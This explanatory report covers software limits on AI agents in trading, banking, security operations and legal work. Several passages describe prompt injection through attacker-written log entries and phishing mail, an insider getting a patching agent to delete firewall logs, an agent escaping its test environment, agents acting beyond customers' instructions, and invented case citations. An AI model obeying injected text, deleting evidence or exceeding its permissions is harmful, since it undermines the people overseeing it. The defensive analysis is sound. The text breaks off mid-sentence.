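A person can approve each supplier payment but not thousands of stock orders a second, so trading firms have to rely on software limits. The best-known example of what happens without such limits is the failure at Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, on 1 August 2012, which involved ordinary software and no AI.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in its 2013 order against Knight. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new orders accidentally activated that function, and it kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer had received all the shares they wanted.

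While trying to fill 212 small customer orders in the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing those positions. Knight needed emergency money from investors within days and merged with another firm the next year.

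Anyone who sets limits on an agent can learn from how Knight failed to stop the error. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers began to malfunction too. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software connected that limit to the system that sent orders, so the account passed $2 million and kept growing.

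The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule of 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Before each order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must be able to reject it if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is outside reasonable bounds
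- it appears to duplicate another order
- it would break a regulatory requirement that applies before the order is placed, such as a trading restriction

The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for some that it can allocate to a customer who is also a registered broker. The rule ended a practice in which some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name and trusted the customers to check them. Even if a hedge fund assures its broker that its trading agent never places an order above $1 million, the broker still needs software that rejects oversized orders.

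The market access rule is a good model for other agents because it gives control of the limit to a party that the agent's owner cannot quickly overrule. But its protection is incomplete because the broker chooses the thresholds, and a foolish order can pass if it isn't unusually large. The rule also didn't protect Knight, which was already subject to it. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule.

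### Who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake

In the examples so far, the agent belongs to the company whose money is at risk. Consumers now have agents too, and the law on those agents' mistakes is less clear.

In the US, Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, though it generally excludes wires and does not protect businesses. A consumer's liability depends mainly on whether the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit can rise to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes afterwards.

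These protections are weaker if the consumer voluntarily gave someone the means of access. In one example from the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer lets a relative or co-worker make transfers. If that person transfers more than the consumer agreed to, the consumer bears the full loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

By analogy, a consumer who gives an agent a banking password and tells it to spend no more than $100 could be liable for all of a $5,000 transfer. But the analogy may not hold, because Regulation E refers to a "person", which can be a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person, or treat the agent as a tool that the consumer used. If a thief tricks a consumer into revealing a password and uses it to make a transfer, the transfer counts as unauthorised.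 It is also unsettled whether the same is true when the thief uses prompt injection to trick the consumer's agent into making the transfer.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way they had arranged with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer has up to 13 months to report it. The customer can consent in advance to a series of payments, but it is unclear how the rules apply if an agent has valid consent for £100 and spends £1,000.

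UK banks must also apply strong customer authentication, which uses two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and an agent cannot provide a fingerprint. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes a possible solution in which the customer passes the check once and the agent receives a token that works only for a limited time and purpose. The current rules do not explicitly provide for this. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent, because the existing ones were written on the assumption that a human starts each payment.

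How fraud rules apply to agents is also unsettled. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat agent fraud similarly, which could be expensive for banks because agents can approve payments quickly. This is only an analogy, though, and a bank could argue that the fraudster deceived the software, not the customer.

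Some companies offer by contract the protection that the law does not yet clearly provide. In April 2026, American Express launched a service with the first purchase protection from a card network for agents' transactions, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Until the law is clearer, anyone who lets an agent pay should assume they will bear any loss and set the agent's limits accordingly.

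### US banks restrict their customers' agents

In October 2026, several large US banks responded to this uncertainty by keeping outside agents away from customers' accounts. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced that the bank won't let outside agents operate in its systems until the protective tools it is building are ready (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*).

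*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises Financial Times and CNBC reports of similar positions at other banks. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions, although customers can give certain providers read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise.

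*Scoop*, an Axios report by Madison Mills (2026), added that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents. Its unnamed sources said banks had found agents working inside accounts with customers' own passwords, usually with their permission. Some agents also seemed to do things customers had not asked for. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson, however, said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The sources also said many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so reports of agents acting independently are hard to verify.

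A customer who shares a password with an agent lets it do everything the customer can, including changing payees and emptying the account. Read-only access through a separate connection is much narrower. The agent's credential does not work for payments, and this enforced limit makes a balance lookup reasonably safe. Madison Mills reports that most banks allow this kind of access or are moving towards it.

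A ban on agents that use customers' passwords is harder to enforce, because a bank can block only the agents it detects, and an agent that controls the customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. For now, the ban depends partly on customers not giving agents their passwords.

The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays 3% or more. Albu reports that Apollo's chief economist estimated that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but blocking customers from moving savings to their own accounts elsewhere protects the bank's profits more than it protects the customers. A bank worried mainly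 about theft could allow such transfers after checking who owns the receiving account.

### What the UK regulator expects

The FCA has so far preferred to explain how existing rules apply to agents, while preparing for possible changes. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

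The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out the regulator's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) describes these expectations in detail in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company built it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time and under stress.

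Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. The FCA wants them to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. Firms should consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. This leaves a bank free to refuse, as the US banks have done.

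Whether a company is regulated depends on what its agents do, even if it calls itself a technology company, and a software update can change what they do. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that an application that only presents financial information may later gain functions that require authorisation. Adding a payment tool to an agent can therefore change its developer's legal duties as well as the agent's risk rating.

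Business Quarter reports that the FCA describes several ways for consumers to give an agent authority. For example, a customer can approve each transaction, or set limits beforehand and let the agent work within them. Approving each transaction is safer for large or unusual payments but tiresome for small ones, and a customer who approves forty payments a day will soon stop reading them.

The FCA has also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. Its examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms test AI products, including in live use. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA's message was that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

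Sheldon Mills had examined in July what such limits would require. His review recommends that consumers be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable consent", meaning consent that covers defined actions within defined limits and that the customer can withdraw. It also recommends that banks be able to verify this consent in real time without asking the customer to log in again at each step.

Existing UK arrangements do only part of this. Open banking, which lets people share account data with other companies' apps and make payments through them, already allows customers to limit their consent in time and scope and to revoke it. But it relies on a person clicking "approve", which suits a single payment better than an agent that may act weeks later at several firms. The UK also has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank may not be able to tell a genuine agent's request from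 an impostor's.

Sheldon Mills also explains why unclear liability slows everything else down. A bank that does not know who will pay for an outside agent's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm each step and ignore any permission given in advance. Bank of America's position fits this prediction. Mills would prefer to develop common standards for agents as part of the FCA's work on open finance, which extends data sharing to savings, insurance and loans. He concedes that this may take longer than companies will wait. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February 2026. The FCA will decide whether to adopt his recommendations.

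### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, makes these records hard to forge by having the customer sign them cryptographically.

Suppose a customer wants two printer cartridges for no more than $60 each and does not want to watch for a sale. In the version that Google announced, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

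1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate, which states the product, the highest price and an expiry date. The customer reads it and signs it with a key stored on their phone.
2. The agent finds a shop that sells the cartridges for $55. The exact items and price go into a cart mandate. If the customer were present, they would sign this too, but here the intent mandate gives the agent permission to go ahead.
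3. The card network and the customer's bank receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.
4. The companies handling the payment can compare the purchase with the signed limits before they accept it.

The signature depends on the exact contents of the mandate. If the agent or a thief changes $60 to $600, the signature no longer matches, and anyone who checks it can detect the change. The customer and the shop can also use the signed mandate as evidence if they later dispute what the customer agreed to.

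However, a signed mandate only limits payments if a company checks each purchase against it and refuses any that exceed it. That company should not be the agent's own developer. Checking a price or a date is easy, but a request such as "a comfortable hotel" is much harder to check because the software has to make another fallible judgement about whether the hotel qualifies.

The limit also has to cover repeated use. An agent could show the same $120 mandate to ten shops and spend $1,200, unless someone keeps a running total or cancels the mandate after its first use. The signature shows only that the authority was valid when the customer gave it, so a customer who withdraws consent on Tuesday is protected on Wednesday only if the bank checks whether the mandate is still in force. Sheldon Mills rightly asks for authority that is valid, live and properly scoped.

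The customer can also sign a bad mandate without reading it. If a malicious web page has caused the agent to write a $600 limit into the draft, the signature authorizes the wrong limit. The phone should therefore display the amount and the seller in a way the agent cannot alter.

Freshfields also describes a simpler limit, a prepaid wallet. The customer puts in $200, and the agent can spend it without asking again. As long as the agent cannot top up the wallet, it can lose at most $200, even if its mandate is vague and no shop checks the mandate.

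## Which actions are safety-critical in security operations

A security operations team watches a company's computers, accounts and email for intruders. Its monitoring software raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a login from Brazil ten minutes after the same employee logged in from Leeds. An analyst investigates, perhaps by phoning the employee. If the login belongs to an intruder, the team disables the account to contain the damage, then recovers by resetting passwords and restoring damaged files from backups.

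Agents can help at every stage of incident response. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests that AI could combine alerts and logs into an account of an incident, and run several response plans at once when incidents pile up. It says a person should still approve destructive recovery steps such as rolling back data. A hospital that restores last night's backup, for example, loses today's test results.

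Containment is often urgent, so the table lists the harm from acting late as well as from acting wrongly. As in the finance section, each rating applies to a tool with no software limits except those in the last column.

| Action | If the agent is wrong | If it acts late or never | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert with background, such as who owns the machine | It uploads a confidential file to an outside scanning service that shares files with other customers | An analyst has to look up the details | Minor if software restricts it to internal records; otherwise safety-critical |
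| Close an alert | An intruder stays in the network and nobody is looking | Real alerts get lost in a long queue | Safety-critical |
| Isolate a machine from the network | A hospital's booking system stops | The intruder moves on to other machines | Safety-critical; safety-related if software limits it to a few ordinary laptops |
| Disable an account | The only administrator on duty cannot log in, or payroll stops because it runs under that account | A thief reads the account's email and approves payments | Safety-critical; safety-related if software limits it to a few ordinary employees |
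| Revoke sessions, which logs a user out everywhere | Automated services across the company stop | The intruder stays logged in | Minor for one employee at a time; safety-critical for the whole company |
| Block an internet address | Customers cannot pay, because the address belongs to the payment processor | Stolen data keeps flowing out | Safety-critical; safety-related if software protects essential addresses |
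| Change a firewall rule | Anyone on the internet can reach a private database | A known gap stays open | Safety-critical |
| Grant permissions | An intruder becomes an administrator | An employee waits for access | Safety-critical |
| Delete logs or mail | Evidence of a break-in, or a customer's order, disappears for good | Employees open a phishing email | Safety-critical; safety-related if software only moves mail to a recoverable folder |

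Disabling an account and revoking its sessions are easy to confuse. Disabling the account blocks new logins, but an intruder who is already inside may hold a session token, a digital pass that can keep working for a while. Revoking the session cancels the pass, but an intruder who knows the password can log in again, so a team often needs to do both quickly. A threat-hunting report from the US security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes one case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

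Unlike the other actions, granting permissions seldom needs to happen at machine speed. *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), a summary of that company's annual security report, quotes the company's view that the core failure is "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". An agent that grants access quickly adds to this problem and usually saves an employee only an hour or two of waiting.

### How fast intruders move

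The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time between compromising a first machine and reaching a second one on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company's 2018 report gave an average of almost two hours.

Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike is already moving away from this metric. In one campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, a firewall or access control blocked the first attempt by one of the attacker's AI agents. The agent switched tactics within 29 seconds, and 17 minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from a central server. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500.

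Other companies measure different stretches of an attack:

- Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the fastest attackers took 72 minutes from first access to stealing data.
- An AI agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.
- Attackers need an average of eight minutes to log in with stolen credentials, as Pogorelec (2026), in *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*, reported from research by the security company Elastic.

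These companies sell security products and have a reason to publicise alarming numbers, and two of the figures cover only the fastest cases or a single case. Many intruders are slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the 2025 investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been reading a company's email for four months, the company loses little by waiting an hour for an analyst to confirm the intrusion.

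Response time matters when an intruder moves fast. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute reported that detection took 19 minutes. Its first response took 19 hours and containment another nine, partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person. Better detection could have saved at most 19 minutes, while an agent with permission to isolate the ticketing server might have saved most of a day.

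### Isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller

Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. Whether an agent should do this without asking depends on the cost of a false alarm, the extra damage an intruder would do before a person could decide, and the chance that the alarm is real. Acting is cheaper on average when that chance is above a break-even point:

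break-even chance = cost of a wrong isolation ÷ (cost of a wrong isolation + cost of waiting)

Suppose an agent sees signs of ransomware on a salesperson's laptop at 3 am. If it isolates the laptop and the alarm is false, the salesperson loses a morning's work, which costs the company $300. If it waits for an analyst and the ransomware is real, the infection spreads and costs an extra $60,000. Isolating the laptop is cheaper on average if the chance of real ransomware is above 300 ÷ 60,300, or about 0.5%, so the agent should isolate it even if 99 out of 100 such alarms are false.

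A domain controller is the server that checks passwords and permissions on a company's Windows network. Suppose the company has only one, and isolating it stops 2,000 employees from working for three hours. At $50 an hour each, that costs $300,000. An intruder on that server could take over every account, so waiting might cost $900,000. The break-even chance is now 25%. If an on-call analyst can decide within five minutes, the cost of waiting might fall to $100,000, which raises the break-even chance to 75%.

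The case for letting an agent isolate a domain controller is weakest when a person can respond quickly, which a company can arrange by paying someone to be on call. Isolating one controller is also much less disruptive when a company has several, as most large companies do. But if each controller shows the same false sign of trouble and the agent isolates them one after another, the disruption is again severe.

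The formula helps a company decide when an agent may act, but it does not change the action's tier. It also needs a realistic estimate of how many alarms are false, and few teams have one. In a SANS Institute survey of 536 security and IT practitioners, only 17% said they formally track the false-positive rate of their AI tools (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*).

Limits on an agent create a risk in security operations that they seldom create in finance. Software that stops an agent from isolating servers prevents needless disruption from false alarms, but it also lets an intruder remain on a server until a person acts.

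### Why closing an alert is safety-critical

Closing an alert can be a safety-critical action for an agent, even though every account still works and every machine stays online. The alert may have been the only thing that would have led someone to investigate an intruder, and the company may not discover the mistake until its files are encrypted. Someone can reopen an alert with one click, but only if they know which one the agent closed by mistake.

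Alerts that look trivial have also become more dangerous. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, often through something as ordinary as a malicious advertisement, and pass their access to a second group that deploys ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion. An agent trained on years of analysts' decisions could learn to treat them as low priority, because analysts used to close such alerts safely.

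Recall, the share of real threats caught, is a better measure than accuracy for an agent that closes alerts. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and two are real, an agent that closes all of them is right 99.8% of the time but has zero recall. In the SANS survey, 25% of practitioners tracked recall, while 45% tracked savings in time and cost, on which an agent that closes every alert would do very well.

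An analyst who reviews a random sample of 50 of those 1,000 closed alerts has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular missed intrusion. The team can learn more by planting simulated attacks and counting how many the agent closes, though the agent may still miss a real attack that looks different from the simulations.

Without an agent, alerts often go unread. A team with time for only 200 of its 1,000 alerts in effect closes the other 800 without reading them, and even an imperfect agent could catch some of the intrusions among them. It makes sense to let the agent rank the whole queue and close exact duplicates, while a person closes anything that involves an administrator's account or an important server. Practitioners seem about this cautious: 37% told SANS they were confident in AI's unreviewed decisions on sorting alerts, and 30% in its ability to confirm that a threat is real.

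### Attackers write some of what the agent reads

A security agent's job is to read material from attackers, whereas a finance agent mostly reads invoices from suppliers and only occasionally a forged one. Attackers write phishing emails, but they also write parts of the logs. Many systems record the username typed in a login attempt, even if the login fails, so an attacker can type a "username" that says the activity is part of an approved test and the alert should be closed.

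The Australian Signals Directorate warns teams to guard against prompt injection when they feed logs into AI systems. In their joint guidance on agents, the Directorate and its partner agencies describe a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. CrowdStrike found attackers injecting malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, but did not say how many of those tools were security tools.

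An attacker can also exploit an agent that follows its instructions perfectly. Suppose an agent disables any account that shows ten suspicious logins in a minute. An intruder can produce ten suspicious logins on each administrator's account, and the agent will lock every administrator out. Training the model to recognise hidden instructions does not help, because there are none. The company needs a limit outside the model, such as a few emergency accounts that the agent cannot disable.

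### The patching agent that deleted the logs

Deleting logs deserves its high rating even when nobody has attacked the agent's model. In the six agencies' scenario, an insider outside the privileged IT group asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs while installing a patch. The agent was able to comply because the organisation had given it broad write access to the file system.

The agent was a confused deputy because no software checked who was making the request. An honest employee could make the same request to free disk space, so a model that refuses obviously malicious instructions might still carry it out.

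The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. A patching agent can still do its job under this rule, since it doesn't need to delete any record of the patches it installs. If storage is running out, a separate program can delete logs when they reach a fixed age. That age should be generous, because Kutscher notes that some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for 90. The record of how an intruder got in may therefore be gone before anyone looks for it.

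### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest loss of access caused by a security tool came from a faulty configuration file, with no attacker or AI agent involved. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent the file to Falcon, its security software, on customers' Windows machines. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows to catch malware, the error crashed the whole computer.

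Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed surgeries.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file, which took some companies days. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to find its recovery key.

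Rating the update as "reversible" would have been correct for CrowdStrike's servers but badly wrong for its customers' computers, because the update broke the connection needed to correct it. An agent can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Security software usually keeps a link open to an isolated laptop so that an analyst can reconnect it remotely. But if the agent isolates the domain controller, and analysts need that server to log in to the security software, they may not be able to undo the isolation. A company should test whether it can undo an action while that action is in effect.

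CrowdStrike had checked the file, but a bug in the checking software let it through. CrowdStrike then sent the file to customers around the world without trying it on a small group first. It has since introduced staged releases for such files. An agent that has to change a setting on 5,000 machines can likewise change ten and wait before changing the rest, unless an intruder is already moving among them.

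### Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Some companies already let software contain intruders without waiting for human approval. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from computers, email and accounts. When these signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is in progress, the feature can disable a compromised account or contain a machine by making other protected machines block its traffic. Analysts can see what it has done and continue the investigation.

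For certain critical servers, including domain controllers, Defender can block specific types of connection and leave the rest working. This is often better than either option in the earlier example, because employees can keep logging in while the intruder loses some routes to other machines. But it is less certain to stop the intruder, who may find a route that is still open.

Administrators can exclude chosen accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic responses. Microsoft discourages exclusions because Defender cannot protect excluded accounts and machines in the same way. An excluded administrator's account is also useful to an intruder because the software will never disable it. A company that excludes an emergency account should therefore lock its password away and have any login alert someone immediately, day or night.

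An analyst can undo containment from the incident page or from Defender's list of past actions. Employees lose working hours until their access is restored, so the company still needs someone on duty with permission to undo the containment.

### What the Australian agency advises, and how to record it

During a test, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. In a statement responding to the test on 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) concluded that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence, but that companies should not assume they will behave as intended. It repeated the joint guidance's advice on minimal permissions and human approval, and said companies should be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.

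Human approval is hard to get within a 29-minute breakout time, let alone one of 27 seconds. The agency's earlier guidance on cyber defence accepts autonomous actions that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. For example, a manager can authorise the agent to isolate up to five laptops a night, while isolating a domain controller would still require approval by phone. Security teams also need to plan how to interrupt the agent, since an agent that can disable any account could disable the account of the person trying to stop it.

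Many companies have not written such decisions down. In the SANS survey, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy. These figures cover uses from explaining a threat to writing code, so they do not show how many agents can disable accounts without a policy. The lack of policies is still worrying, because two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year. Managers may not notice the gap, since Bromiley found that 50% of security leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

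A simple table with one row per workflow, such as removing phishing emails, is enough to start with. Each row states how independently the agent may perform each type of action. For example, the agent might search mailboxes and quarantine suspicious messages on its own, but need approval to delete anything permanently. The row also lists the person who answers for the agent's mistakes, the harm that could still happen, and an expiry date. If nobody renews the row by then, the agent has to ask before every action.

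The table is only a record, so someone has to turn each row into permissions. This is easy to get wrong when one agent works in several workflows. Suppose the agent may delete old test files on its own but needs approval to delete email. If it uses one login with permission to delete both, nothing stops it from deleting email without approval. The agent needs a separate login for each workflow, and software outside the model has to choose which one it gets.

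## Which actions are safety-critical in legal work

A legal agent mostly produces text, so the danger of an action depends largely on where the text goes. If an agent working for a builder's lawyer writes in a draft that the builder's faulty pipe caused a flood, the lawyer can delete the sentence, but if the agent emails it to the flooded neighbour's lawyer, the neighbour may be able to use it as evidence.

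The table rates nine common actions. As in the finance and security tables, the ratings apply when the only software limits are those in the last column. Producing documents means handing them to an opponent who has a legal right to see them, which in a large lawsuit can involve hundreds of thousands of emails.

| Action | Plausible worst outcome | Who can undo it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search case law | The agent returns a case that does not exist, and a lawyer cites it in court | The lawyer, by looking up the case before citing it | Minor if a lawyer reads every case and the search provider keeps queries confidential; otherwise safety-critical |
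| Summarise documents | The summary omits a clause that lets the landlord end a lease early, and the client signs | The lawyer, until the client relies on the summary | Minor if a lawyer checks it against the documents; otherwise safety-critical |
| Draft a document | A false statement survives into the final version | The lawyer, until someone sends or signs it | Minor if the agent cannot send it and a lawyer really checks it; otherwise safety-critical |
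| Send advice to a client | The client gives up a valid claim | The lawyer, until the client acts | Safety-critical |
| Write to the other side | The agent accepts a poor settlement or attaches a confidential memo | The other side, if it agrees; sometimes a court | Safety-critical |
| Produce documents | The opponent reads the lawyer's view of the client's weak points | A court can order the document's return, but the opponent has already read it | Safety-critical |
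| File with a court | The judge dismisses the client's case | The judge or an appeal court | Safety-critical |
| Accept or end a contract | The client owes millions, or loses its only supplier | The other party, if it agrees; a court in limited cases | Safety-critical |
| Enter a deadline | The client loses the right to appeal | Anyone at the firm beforehand; afterwards, sometimes nobody | Safety-critical if the firm relies on the entry; minor if someone else works out the date independently |

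### When text becomes a legal act

Text becomes a legal act when sending, signing or filing it changes someone's rights or duties, as with an acceptance of an offer or a notice to end a lease. The same wording does not have this effect while it is still a draft.

Whether the sender appears to have authority also matters. Suppose a firm lets its agent send email from a partner's mailbox but instructs it never to settle a case. If the agent accepts a $40,000 offer, the opponent sees only an ordinary email from the partner. The firm may then have to argue in court that the settlement is invalid because of an instruction the opponent never saw.

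For documents filed in US federal civil cases, the crucial step is the signature. The rule, which appears in full in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one attorney to sign every pleading and written motion in their own name. A party without a lawyer signs personally. Anyone who presents such a document to the court certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry:

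- it has no improper purpose, such as causing delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation
- its denials of the other side's claims are also reasonable

An agent is not an attorney and cannot give this certification, but a document it files may count as certified by a lawyer. Under Rule 5, a filing through a lawyer's electronic court account counts as the lawyer's signature if the lawyer authorised it and their name is in the signature block. A partner who gives an agent that login and general permission to file could end up certifying briefs they have never opened. Lawyers already often sign court documents without considering what the signature means, as Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

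### Contracts that no person has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human customer.

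The drafters mainly had programs with preset rules in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated software that acts autonomously and left courts free to apply the Act to it. Section 14 removes only the objection that no human was involved in forming the contract. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the agents reached an agreement and on what terms.

Suppose a factory needs 1,000 valves, but its purchasing agent orders 10,000 from a supplier's sales agent. The factory may have to pay for all of them. Section 10 gives some protection to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to correct it and the individual promptly reports it and returns the goods. It does not give this protection to a company whose own agent made the mistake. The factory would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which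 usually helps only if the supplier had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

If a contract lets either party terminate by email to a named address, an agent may be able to end it with one message. The other party then has no duty to take the customer back at the old price.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also become liable for an unsigned statement that forms no contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, which Air Canada did not allow.

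Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that, although another page gave the correct rule, a customer had no reason to trust one page over the other. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

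The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary, and a company that deploys an agent would be unwise to expect a better result elsewhere. The award was small, but it covered only one claim. If 5,000 passengers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, Air Canada would have owed about $3.3 million.

A similar mistake by a law firm's chatbot could do more damage. If the chatbot tells a visitor that they have three years to sue when they have two, the visitor may lose the whole claim.

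### Invented citations and their penalties

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and language models sometimes invent cases. In the first well-known example, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them when the court asked questions. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled assuming that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the mistake.

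Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the US, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

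Most of the financial penalties are small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among US entries that involve a lawyer and record a sum above $1. The largest penalty was in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts it at $110,204.38, most of it the other side's legal fees. Three briefs had cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations. One of the lawyers then refiled the argument without the fake cases but did not admit the problem.

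The client, Joanne Couvrette, may have lost far more. She was seeking $12 million, and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again unless an appeal succeeds. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge also held her partly responsible, because there was uncontradicted evidence that she had probably used the AI herself.

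The client in another case seems to have been less at fault. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a lawyer's brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist. The lawyer's written explanation to the court contained a false quotation, and a later brief cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against the client, a company accused of trademark infringement and selling stolen goods, so it lost without a trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's remedy is now to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

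Courts have also taken away lawyers' ability to work:

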